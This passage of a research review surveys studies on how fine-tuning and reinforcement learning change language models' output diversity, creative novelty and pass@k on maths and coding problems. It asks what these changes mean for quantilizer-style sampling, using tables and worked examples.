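TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, gives more direct evidence that tuning can make correct answers harder to find. The pretrained model answered correctly on 10.0% of attempts and Think on 8.6%, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts fell from 28.5% to 19.3%. Think's correct answers were concentrated on fewer questions, and on the others it tended to repeat the misconception. The share fell by nearly the same amount for Instruct, while all six RL-Zero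 models stayed between 27% and 31%. Correct answers were uncommon but not extremely rare, so the result may not extend to answers that appear once in a thousand attempts.

### Stories that improved and became alike

The conflict between quality and variety is clearest in creative writing, because readers want stories to differ. Karouzos and colleagues had each model write 16 stories for each of 500 prompts. The Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of different outputs, was 6.9 for the pretrained model and 2.6 for both tuned models, Think and Instruct. An AI judge still preferred the tuned models' stories almost every time.

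Most of both changes happened in SFT.

| | Embedding distance | Wins against the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.54 | |
| Think after SFT | 0.24 | 97% |
| Think after SFT and DPO | 0.21 | 98% |
| Think, finished | 0.20 | 97% |
| Instruct after SFT | 0.28 | 93% |
| Instruct after SFT and DPO | 0.23 | 97% |
| Instruct, finished | 0.20 | 97% |

The later stages made Think's stories a little more alike with almost no gain in quality. Instruct's DPO stage raised the win rate from 93% to 97%, but its final stage reduced variety again without a clear benefit. A developer who cared about variety might therefore stop early. The similarity seems to lie in subject and theme, since an inference classifier still found more contradictions than implications between the stories, and their wording became more varied.

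The win rate compares one ordinary story from each model, so it is a poor measure of the best stories either can produce. A pretrained story won about 3% of the time. If those wins reflect real merit and not noise in the judging, a batch of 100 pretrained stories would contain about three that beat a typical tuned one. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose one of the best in the batch. But it could also choose from the best of 100 tuned stories, and the experiment doesn't test which selection would be better.

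The AI judge may share the raters' preference for familiar writing and so undervalue some of the pretrained model's more unusual stories. It is unlikely to be wrong about the overall difference, since pretrained models often ramble or drift from the prompt. But when it compares the best stories, even a mild preference for familiar writing could decide the result.

### Sampling settings and model size

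With only 16 samples, the Olmo 3 experiment was already unlikely to show rare answers, and its sampling settings made them even less likely to appear. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power of 1/0.6. If an unusual turn in a story depends on a token that is 1,000 times less likely than the most likely token, this temperature makes it 100,000 times less likely than that token. They also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which would discard the unusual token if the most likely one had nearly all the probability.

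These settings don't explain the average loss of diversity. Every model used them, and switching the pretrained model to its recommended settings, a temperature of 1 and a stricter top-p, increased its embedding distance by only about 14%. However, the part of the distribution that the original settings discard is the part that matters for a quantilizer. The studies of Reddit and news summaries sampled at temperature 1, but none of their measures would identify an exceptional summary.

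Nearly all the models in these experiments have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants probably have. The limited evidence on size doesn't suggest that the problem disappears in larger models. Kirk and colleagues saw the same pattern in an older family of models at five sizes. In West and Potts's random-number test, every 70B model, including the pretrained one, spread its numbers less evenly than its 8B counterpart. Testing leading assistants this way would require their pretrained versions, which their developers generally don't release.

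## Studies that score quality and novelty together

Tuned models mostly do better in studies that score quality together with novelty or variety. Their outputs score higher on average, and a few dozen samples from them tend to contain more variety once poor answers are discounted. Much of what tuning removes therefore seems to be poor answers. These studies are weaker evidence about rare excellent answers, because their samples are small and their standard of quality is usually low or set by an AI judge.

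### A score that requires both quality and originality

An output can be original because it is nonsense, and a copied poem can impress a reader who doesn't recognize it. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, therefore give each output two scores between 0 and 1. Originality is the share of its n-grams (runs of n words) that don't occur in the model's training data. Quality is a grade from GPT-4o. They call the harmonic mean of the two novelty:

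novelty = 2 · quality · originality / (quality + originality).

With the harmonic mean, a line of poetry with a quality of 0.6 and an originality of 0.7 scores 0.65 (0.84/1.3). A line of gibberish with a quality of 0.1 and an originality of 1 scores only 0.18, compared with 0.55 with an ordinary average.

The measure needs models with public training data, so Padmakumar and colleagues compared the pretrained OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, with OLMo-7B-Instruct, which was further trained with SFT and DPO. The models finished simple children's stories, wrote single lines of poetry to instructions, and solved practical problems by using everyday objects in unusual ways. GPT-4o graded the outputs, and its grades correlated with people's at 0.53 to 0.62. The table gives the change from the pretrained to the tuned model for runs of five words.

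| Task | Quality | Originality | Average novelty | Novelty of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.766 to 0.852 | 0.374 to 0.422 | 0.477 to 0.547 | 0.728 to 0.735 |
| Lines of poetry | 0.394 to 0.617 | 0.413 to 0.705 | 0.258 to 0.594 | 0.810 to 0.917 |
| Tool use | 0.458 to 0.620 | 0.520 to 0.559 | 0.434 to 0.560 | 0.695 to 0.738 |

The tuned model did better on every measure. The largest gain was in poetry, where the pretrained model's average novelty was only 0.258. Its average quality and originality would give a novelty of about 0.40 if every line had the same ratio of quality to originality. The actual figure is much lower because many lines scored high on one and low on the other.

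The tuned model was also ahead in the top 10% of outputs on all three tasks, whether the researchers counted runs of four, five or six words. But its lead was much smaller there than on average: 0.007 instead of 0.070 on stories, 0.107 instead of 0.336 on poetry, and 0.043 instead of 0.126 on tool use. Some of this narrowing is inevitable because scores can't exceed 1. Even so, the averages overstate the tuned model's advantage among the best outputs, which are the ones a quantilizer would select.

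This top 10% also differs from the top 10% that a quantilizer chooses from. Each model answered 250 prompts per task, once each, so the top 10% is the best 25 answers, each to a different prompt. Some of them probably rank highly because their prompts were easy. A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt could do as well on this test as one with hundreds of good answers to each prompt. And if every prompt had an excellent answer that the model gives once in 1,000 samples, the 250 answers would have only a 22% chance of including even one of these.

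The comparison also uses only one pair of models, as Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge. Their revised paper, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025), adds the OLMo-2 family and improves the quality judgments. It still finds that tuning reliably raises novelty, but attributes the gain to better quality. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) gives some evidence that originality rises too. It measures how much an output differs in meaning from the closest text in the pretraining data, and finds that tuning made the small SmolLM models more novel even apart from changes in style.

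### The creativity index and a conflicting result

In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) found the opposite for originality. Their creativity index is higher when less of a text can be pieced together from phrases already on the web. For a minimum length L, a word counts as unique if no run of L or more words containing it appears in a collection of 900 million web documents. The index sums the share of unique words over a range of values of L.

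In a ten-word sentence whose only web match of five words or more is its first six words, four words are unique at L = 5 and L = 6, and all ten are unique at L = 7. The index over these three lengths is 0.4 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.8, compared with 3 for a sentence with no matches.

Lu and colleagues gave models the opening sentence of a passage from a novel and had them write several paragraphs. They compared GPT-3, LLaMA 2 and OLMo with versions tuned with what they call RLHF (OLMo's was tuned with SFT and DPO). The index fell by an average of 30.1% after tuning when only exact matches counted, and by 8.9% when close paraphrases counted too. Tuned models apparently use more stock phrasing, with a smaller loss of originality in content. Lu and colleagues suspect that training teaches models a style that people prefer.

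Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because they searched different texts for matches. Lu and colleagues searched general web text, while Padmakumar and colleagues searched the models' own training data. A phrase that is common on the web but absent from the training data would count as derivative in the first search and original in the second.

This could explain part of the conflict, but it is not fully convincing. OLMo's training data consist largely of public internet text, so it is unclear why the switch would turn a fall into a rise. Padmakumar and colleagues also searched the data used for tuning, which can only have lowered the tuned model's measured originality. The kind of writing may matter as much, since one study used several paragraphs of a novel and the other used much shorter or more practical texts. Lu and colleagues' figure also averages three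 model families, and OLMo may differ from the other two. Running both measures on the same outputs would help settle the question.

### What professional writers judge to be creative

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines whether unusual wording has much to do with excellence, which is the more important question for a quantilizer. In the study, 26 professional writers read 50 passages of *New Yorker* fiction and 50 passages that OLMo-7B and OLMo-2 32B wrote from summaries of the *New Yorker* passages. The writers judged whether individual expressions made sense on their own, fitted their context and were novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three conditions. The study collected 8,618 ratings, including those from a small follow-up on other models.

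Writers were more likely to call an expression creative if its wording was unusual. An increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty nearly doubled the odds. But novelty was a poor way to find creative expressions. About 91% of ratings for the most unusual quarter of expressions were not "creative", and about a quarter of the expressions that at least one writer called creative were less unusual than average. One of these, "Even when you're here, you're not here", uses only ordinary words, but a writer praised it for conveying emotional distance.

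Saakyan and colleagues found that more unusual expressions in the models' passages were less likely to fit their context. They found no such pattern in the human passages. When a model departs from familiar wording, it is therefore often making a mistake. This supports the view that much of the originality lost in tuning had little value. It also makes a high originality score weak evidence of a good output, even in the combined measure that Padmakumar and colleagues use.

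In the follow-up, the writers rated five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, two leading models of 2025. The odds of an expression being creative were about half as high in these passages as in human writing, almost the same ratio as for OLMo-7B. Ten passages are a small sample. The study also didn't compare any model before and after tuning, so it can't show whether tuning caused the gap.

AI judges may fail to detect such a gap. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people's scores for human and AI stories differed significantly on only two of 11 aspects of creativity, authenticity and elaboration, and both favoured the AI stories. An AI judge's scores differed significantly from people's on all 11. On several aspects, including originality and overall creativity, it gave every AI story a perfect score, even though the stories came from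 different models. A quantilizer with this judge as its utility function U could not rank the stories, so it would sample from the base distribution D.

AI judges do better on narrower questions. Saakyan and colleagues found that an AI judge's novelty ratings matched expert writers' preferences on a separate dataset better than an n-gram measure did, although the models they tested had trouble spotting expressions that didn't fit their context. People can also struggle to judge quality. In *CreativeInstruct* (2026), three students with technical backgrounds compared sets of five outputs from two models. They agreed well on which set was more creative, but agreed less often than chance would predict on which was better quality. The sample was small, but the result suggests that G, the set of good enough outputs, may be hard to define for creative writing without expert readers.

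### Variety among acceptable outputs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, address cross-sample diversity directly. They argue that variety has practical value only among outputs that are good enough to use, and they call this effective semantic diversity. Their main test uses 108 open-ended programming tasks that specify the form of the input but leave it to the model to decide what the program does. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input. Two valid programs count as the same if they produce identical outputs on all the tests, however different their code looks. In its simplest form the score is

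effective diversity = (number of different valid programs) / (number of samples).

If 20 of 32 programs run and together they show 8 different behaviours, the score is 8/32, or 0.25. The 12 broken programs add nothing to the score, although they might rate as very diverse on an embedding measure.

For stories, where nothing can be executed, an AI judge (GPT-4.1 mini) rated quality and similarity between 0 and 1. Each pair of stories then scores

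quality of the first · quality of the second · (1 − similarity).

The study used models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 and drew 32 samples per prompt. The table compares models that had only SFT with models that also had preference optimization or reinforcement learning. The numbers are standardized effect sizes, or the difference in scores divided by their typical spread. Effects above 0.8 are conventionally considered large, and a positive number means the further-trained models scored higher.

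| | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Variety, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Effective diversity | +0.77 | +1.54 |
| Variety among valid outputs only | −1.31 | not reported |

Further training reduced diversity on the usual measures, as in most earlier studies. But pretrained models had lower effective diversity than every kind of tuned model, because so few of their outputs were usable. A tuned model is therefore probably the better choice for an operator who wants as many different working programs as possible from 32 samples.

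The last row of the table shows why this may not hold for a quantilizer. The further-trained models produced more valid programs than the SFT models, but repeated themselves more among those programs. These are separate changes, like the removal of errors and the narrowing among correct answers in the Olmo 3 experiment. In 32 samples, the greater number of valid programs more than makes up for the repetition, but the balance can change with more samples.

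Suppose 20% of a pretrained model's programs are valid and spread evenly across 100 behaviours, while 90% of a tuned model's programs are valid but spread evenly across only 20. In 32 samples, the pretrained model produces about 6 different valid programs on average and the tuned model about 15. The counts are about equal after 110 samples. After 1,000, the pretrained model has produced about 86, while the tuned model has produced at most 20. Shypula and colleagues say that some models might run out of new programs sooner than others, and recommend testing this with larger samples.

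The scores can also rise with quality even when variety doesn't. In much of the analysis, the researchers compare programs in pairs and count a valid program and a broken one as different. If 3 of 32 programs run and all three do the same thing, the pairwise score is 0.18. If 16 run and all do the same thing, it is 0.52, although the model has produced no new behaviour. The story formula effectively squares quality. Two stories with a quality of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.2 score 0.13, while two with a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.7 score 0.24. AI judges can give AI stories very generous scores, so the second pair's lead may partly reflect the judge's preferences.

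Both tests also set a low standard. A trivial program can pass if it runs, and an unremarkable story can earn some credit. The results therefore apply to a set G that includes most competent answers, and tuning clearly raises coverage of such a set.

*Narrative Flattening* (2026) compared human story continuations with those of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model at four points: after pretraining, SFT, DPO and RLVR. With tuning, topic changes became more uniform, neutral narration replaced intense emotion, and style varied less between stories. These changes would not make any single story invalid, but they could matter to an operator looking for an intense or oddly structured one.

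### Several answers combined into one

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that tuning preserves most useful variety by combining it in a single answer. A pretrained model asked how to manage time better might suggest a to-do list in one sample, fewer meetings in another and something irrelevant in a third. A tuned model gives one long answer that includes both useful suggestions and leaves out the irrelevant one. Its samples are similar because each already contains most of the useful suggestions.

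Lake and colleagues compared the pretrained Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 questions about disputed topics and 50 open-ended questions from online forums. On the disputed topics, the chat model's answers were 11 times as long as the pretrained model's, and GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 4.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.2 for the pretrained model's. The share of words that two answers to the same question had in common rose from 0.17 for the pretrained model to 0.36 for the chat model. The pretrained model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides.

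To see whether anything useful had disappeared, they sampled five pretrained answers per question and had GPT-4 judge how much of the information in each also appeared in the chat model's answer. On the forum questions, pretrained answers with a lot of information missing from the chat model's answer were usually unhelpful, and the helpful ones were mostly covered. The same held when they put three example exchanges in the pretrained model's prompt, which is a fairer test because it made the pretrained answers much more helpful.

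A quantilizer's operator still has reasons for caution. Five samples have only a 0.5% chance of including an answer that the model gives once in 1,000 tries. Lake and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which suppresses rare wording even more than the 0.6 used in the Olmo 3 experiment. GPT-4 judged helpfulness and may have marked down useful but unfamiliar ideas. The researchers note that they tested only question answering and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

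Combining several answers into one also works better for a list of tips than for a story or an essay. A short story can't hold ten plots, and a balanced summary of a debate can't replace the best one-sided essay. Even when the chat model's answer includes a rare idea, it may give it only one sentence, while a pretrained sample might have developed it in full.

Lake and colleagues also tested whether the pretrained model could reproduce the chat model's behaviour without further training. They gave it examples of the chat model's answers and a summary of the answer it should match. On the forum questions, the closest of its five attempts was about as similar to the chat model's answer as the chat model's answers were to one another (0.33 against 0.34). They conclude that tuning mostly selects from what the pretrained model could already do. If so, an operator might get much of a tuned model's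 quality by prompting a pretrained one well. However, the summaries supplied much of the content in this test.

### How average novelty can rise while coverage falls

All these results can hold for the same model. Suppose a prompt has four kinds of answer with the quality and originality scores below, and tuning changes their probabilities as shown.

| Kind of answer | Quality | Originality | Novelty | Probability before tuning | Probability after tuning |
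|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambling | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 49.9% | 2% |
| Full of stock phrases | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 30% | 3% |
| Polished but conventional | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 20% | 94.995% |
| Excellent | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.1% | 0.005% |

Average novelty, measured with Padmakumar and colleagues' formula, rises from 0.38 to 0.60 because polished answers replace rambling ones. Average originality falls from 0.61 to 0.50 because the rambling answers were the most original. Lu and colleagues found a change in the same direction. Cross-sample diversity, the chance that two samples are of different kinds, drops from 62% to 10%. Coverage of the excellent answer falls from one in 1,000 to one in 20,000, the same twentyfold fall as in the earlier quantilizer example.

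An experimenter who drew one answer to each of 250 such prompts would notice the higher average but probably not the lost coverage. For both models, the top 10% of answers would be almost entirely polished ones and would score about 0.62.

Average novelty would be nearly the same if tuning had made the excellent answer more common. If the tuned model gave that answer 2% of the time and the polished answer 93% of the time, average novelty would be 0.61 instead of 0.60, even though the excellent answer would be 400 times as common as in the table.

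## Repeated sampling on tasks with checkable answers

Mathematics and programming problems allow the most direct test of how tuning affects rare good outputs. A program can check every answer, so testers can draw hundreds of samples per problem and see which solutions are rare. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes correct answers much more common on average. On some hard problems, though, it makes them so rare that hundreds of samples no longer contain one, while on others correct answers appear for the first time. In most experiments with standard methods, the losses outweigh the gains, by up to about ten percentage points. The balance depends on how long the training runs and what it rewards.

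### Pass@k and coverage

If G is the set of correct answers to one problem, coverage g is the model's success rate per attempt. The probability that at least one of k answers is correct is then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − g)ᵏ.

Benchmarks report the average over many problems, which is ordinary accuracy at k = 1 and roughly the share of problems with g above 1/k at large k. At k = 256, for example, a problem with g = 1/50 counts as 0.99 of a solved problem, one with g = 1/256 as 0.63, and one with g = 1/20,000 as about 0.01.

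Testers don't know g, so they draw n answers (at least k), count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as

1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c wrong answers) / (ways to choose k of all n answers).

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one, which makes the estimate right on average. If 2 of 256 answers are correct, the estimated pass@128 is 75%. Putting the observed success rate of 2/256 into the first formula gives only 63%, and this method's estimates are too low on average.

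Pass@k counts all correct answers equally. If a model still produces the routine proof of a theorem but no longer produces an ingenious one, its score doesn't change. The measure therefore captures rare good outputs only on problems where all correct answers are rare.

### How accuracy can rise while pass@k falls

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B, and training makes the model better at A and worse at B.

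| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on A | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Success rate on B | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Average pass@1 | 25.5% | 47.5% |
| Average pass@5 | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Average pass@500 | 99.7% | 52.4% |

Training nearly doubles single-attempt accuracy, but the untrained model is already slightly ahead at five attempts. With 500 attempts, the untrained model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model has only a 5% chance of solving B. Training raises the average number of attempts needed to solve B from 100 to 10,000.

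### Pretrained models overtake RLVR models

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions trained with RLVR without prior SFT. They used six benchmarks, drawing 128 samples per problem on most of them and 1,024 on the competition sets AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

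The RLVR models led at k = 1. Once k reached the tens or hundreds, the pretrained models caught up and then overtook them on all six benchmarks. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the pretrained 32B model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two other RLVR models, chosen for their strong results on AIME, started nearly 30 points ahead of their pretrained versions on that benchmark but were eventually overtaken too. Programming and visual reasoning tests showed the same pattern, although the starting models in those tests had already had some tuning.

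The difference comes mostly from problems that the starting model solved and the RLVR model did not. Of the 30 AIME problems, the pretrained 7B model solved 23 at least once and the RLVR model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the RLVR model failed on four that its starting model could solve and solved one that its starting model could not.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) give more exact crossing points for another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after 20 training passes through a set of competition problems. The pretrained model overtook the GRPO-trained version between 4 and 8 samples per problem on MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems, and between 8 and 16 on AIME 2025.

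Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, which shows how the loss develops. They used GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and tested the model on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
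| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 steps brought most of the gain in accuracy with almost no drop in pass@256. On MATH-500, models trained with any of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried in this set-up beat the pretrained model even at k = 256, so their statement that pretrained models consistently win at large k is too strong. Most of the drop in pass@256 came after step 150. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy on Omni-MATH rose by 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern on two harder benchmarks. From the fifth pass through the training data to the twentieth, average accuracy rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

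Some obvious remedies did not help much. A small KL penalty left accuracy about the same but greatly lowered pass@128, although the formula for the optimum would suggest the opposite. Raising the temperature until the RLVR model's outputs were as unpredictable as the pretrained model's recovered only a little of the loss.

Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the reasoning in RLVR models' answers already exists in the pretrained model. They found that the pretrained model gave an RLVR model's answers a high probability per token, comparable to that of its own more likely answers. But this test covered only two problems. If the claim holds generally, an operator could get anything that RLVR can supply from the pretrained model by drawing more samples.

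The claim doesn't hold for all tuning. A Qwen model fine-tuned on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat the pretrained model it started from at every k. A stronger model can evidently supply solutions that the pretrained model almost never produces.

### Supervised fine-tuning can have the same effect

SFT can also raise accuracy and lower pass@k without new solutions from a stronger teacher. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on 30,000 reworded maths problems with solutions. They made ten passes through the data and drew 100 samples per test problem at points during training. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 tended to peak early and then decline.

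After long training, Gemma solved a typical GSM8K problem either nearly always or nearly never, as with A and B in the example above. Its samples for each problem had converged on one answer, and often on one line of reasoning. If that answer was wrong, more samples mostly repeated the mistake.

This comparison is between early and late stages of SFT, so it doesn't show that the final models fell below the pretrained ones. The effect was also weaker in a larger experiment, where Dang and colleagues trained a 7B model on 114,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Pass@16 and pass@32 on AIME 2024 kept improving, but the gains eventually slowed.

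*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent loss of this kind in RL-trained models, but it tested only up to k = 10 samples, so it would miss a loss that appears only after dozens. Some of the models had also been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions before RL.

### Why training misses rare solutions

RLVR can reinforce a correct answer only if the model produces it during training. Developers often draw just 8 answers per problem. If the success rate is 1 in 100, all 8 are wrong 92% of the time, and at 1 in 1,000 they are all wrong more than 99% of the time. Because GRPO only compares answers with one another, a group of 8 wrong answers has no effect. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems may make the rare solution even rarer before the model produces it. If the model does produce it in time, training makes it more common, so which rare solutions survive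 depends partly on chance.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, makes this argument and predicts that losses concentrate on problems whose correct answers are rare but findable, which is the loss a quantilizer's operator would fear. Zhou reports experiments that confirm the prediction, but they are poor evidence. The main scores for the pretrained model and for one GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, although Zhou presents them as new measurements. The paper also counts 654 lost problems in the "rare but findable" group but only 201 in the whole test. The argument is plausible without these numbers, and the theorem of Huang and colleagues shows that a good answer can nearly vanish even when training doesn't depend on which answers happen to be sampled.

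Dang and colleagues proved a related result for problems with several equally good answers. If training has no KL penalty and the steps are small enough, both REINFORCE and GRPO end up putting all the probability on one of them. Whichever answer gets ahead by chance is sampled more often, so training reinforces it more often. This doesn't lower pass@k, because the remaining answer is correct, but it would remove an unusual solution that started out less likely.

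### Lucky guesses

A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, and a model given enough attempts may well guess the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random each time would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that such guesses explain why pretrained models seem to catch up. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if both the answer and its written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) are correct. An 8B model derived from DeepSeek-R1 judged each answer's reasoning several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand. They compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained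 with RLVR.

The pretrained model caught up as before on the ordinary measure, but on the stricter measure the RLVR model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the pretrained model's training data ended. The difference was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where both models solved most problems within a few attempts, and the RLVR model showed no improvement on Minerva.

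Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding final answers could improve reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time, and a fifth of the model's attempts use correct reasoning. The average reward is then 0.26. The average for correct reasoning is 0.64 higher and the average for flawed reasoning is 0.16 lower, so training favours correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. The argument fails on problems where flawed reasoning reliably produces the right answer. In their training run, some of the reasoning behind correct answers to easy questions stayed flawed even when nearly all the answers were right.

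Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning for the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, the pretrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They also removed AIME problems whose answers a model could guess without reasoning, and the pattern remained.

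However, their standard for sound reasoning may have been lenient. One of the two AIME solutions they print as examples of correct reasoning contains two errors that cancel out, so Wen and colleagues' concern is justified in this case. The pretrained model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, and so reaches the right answer of 73.

Guessing can't fully explain why pretrained or less trained models caught up, because they also caught up on programming, where a program that passes a full set of unit tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. The AI judge may also have favoured the RLVR model, since the judge counts incomplete reasoning as incorrect and RLVR models tend to write out more steps. Guesses probably inflate pretrained models' scores substantially on AIME at k = 1,024 and much less elsewhere. The appropriate measure for a quantilizer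 depends on G. A lucky guess is as good as a derivation if the operator needs only a number that a program can confirm, but it is worthless if the operator needs a proof.

### Longer training and more samples per problem

Another objection is that most RLVR experiments stop too early and cover too few subjects for a model to discover anything new. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) was an attempt to fix this by training for thousands of steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. Its developers reported reasoning patterns that the starting model lacked. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL's developers also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

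Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *BroRL* that ProRL's 1.5B model stopped improving after about 3,000 training steps and then got worse at mathematics. Drawing 512 answers per problem during training, instead of 16, made it improve again.

They explain this by looking at a single training step. Correct tokens in the sample gain probability and incorrect ones lose it, and both changes raise the total probability of correct tokens. Correct tokens outside the sample can lose probability, which sometimes outweighs the gains. A larger sample leaves out fewer tokens, so the total is more likely to rise. In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, small samples made some correct tokens less likely, while very large ones made every correct token more likely.

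Realistic sample sizes only partly protect rare answers. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is missing from 512 samples 60% of the time, compared with 99% of the time for 8 samples. The guarantee also applies only to the total probability of correct answers to one problem. It does not cover an ingenious answer that competes with a routine one, or how updates on one problem affect another.

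Yuan and colleagues provide direct evidence that a model trained with RLVR can solve problems that the pretrained model never solved. They identified problems on which the pretrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed in all 256 attempts, then retested the model on them after each pass through the training data. The model learned to solve some of them, mostly early in training, but over time it lost the ability to solve a larger number of previously solvable problems.

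Part of this movement in both directions is chance. If a model solves a problem in 0.2% of samples, there is a 60% chance that 256 samples will contain no correct answer, and a 40% chance that the next 256 will contain at least one, even if the model hasn't changed. But chance alone would not produce the steady net decline.

### Training for pass@k

Ordinary RLVR maximizes average accuracy, so raising a problem's success rate by one point is worth the same whether it starts at 0.1% or at 50%. If the goal is pass@k, the value of a small increase in g is

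k(1 − g)ᵏ⁻¹.

At k = 256, the derivative of pass@k with respect to the success rate is about 198 when the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and practically zero when it succeeds once in 8. A developer who cares about pass@256 should therefore spend almost no effort on problems that the model already solves once in 8 attempts. Yuan and colleagues point out that most updates in standard RLVR go to those problems. These updates can't meaningfully raise pass@256, but they do narrow the model's output.

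Their remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, weights each problem by its expected value for pass@k, with k set to 16, given how many of 8 attempts succeeded. By their formula, a problem with no successes gets a weight of 6, and problems with one, two or three successes get about 2.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Problems with four or more successes get no update. When all eight attempts fail, training makes those wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for answers the model has not tried. The method also gives correct answers a smaller reward than usual.

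The table compares pass@256 for the pretrained model, for standard training with REINFORCE and for the new method.

| | Pretrained | REINFORCE | Boundary gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

Boundary gating avoided the losses on all four benchmarks and kept most of the gain in accuracy. On OlympiadBench, accuracy was 28.5% for the pretrained model, 37.1% with boundary gating and 39.6% with GRPO. The improvement on AIME was only three more problems solved, 19 instead of 16. These results suggest that the method preserved the range of problems the pretrained model could solve, and may have extended it slightly. They all come from 7B-scale models trained on one set of problems.

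Yuan and colleagues cite six other methods that change the reward or the updates to improve pass@k or preserve variety. A related idea is to give a correct answer a larger reward if the model assigns it a low probability, like the proposal described earlier to divide each reward by the answer's probability. This could protect an ingenious solution that competes with a routine one, which pass@k would not, since it counts either as a success. Like ordinary RLVR, neither approach can reward a correct answer that never appears in the training samples.

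### The dispute in late 2026

Recent papers disagree more about how far RLVR can take a model than about what standard RLVR does. *Flat-RLVR* (October 2026) reports that GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the pretrained model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. These gains and losses nearly cancel, so an average pass@256 that hardly changes can hide many individual losses. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) concludes that RLVR changes a model's output probabilities but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors, which fits the view that RLVR mainly reweights existing abilities. By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the right sequence of training problems can take a model beyond what its pretrained version could do.

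Given the newly solved problems and the results of training for pass@k, RLVR now seems able to add capabilities, contrary to the original claim. Pretrained models' advantage at large k also seems to be more than an artefact of guessing. With few samples per problem and long training, RLVR removes some solutions that the pretrained model could find within a few hundred attempts. Nobody has shown how common this is in the largest models. The models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and the tests rarely go beyond 1,024 samples.

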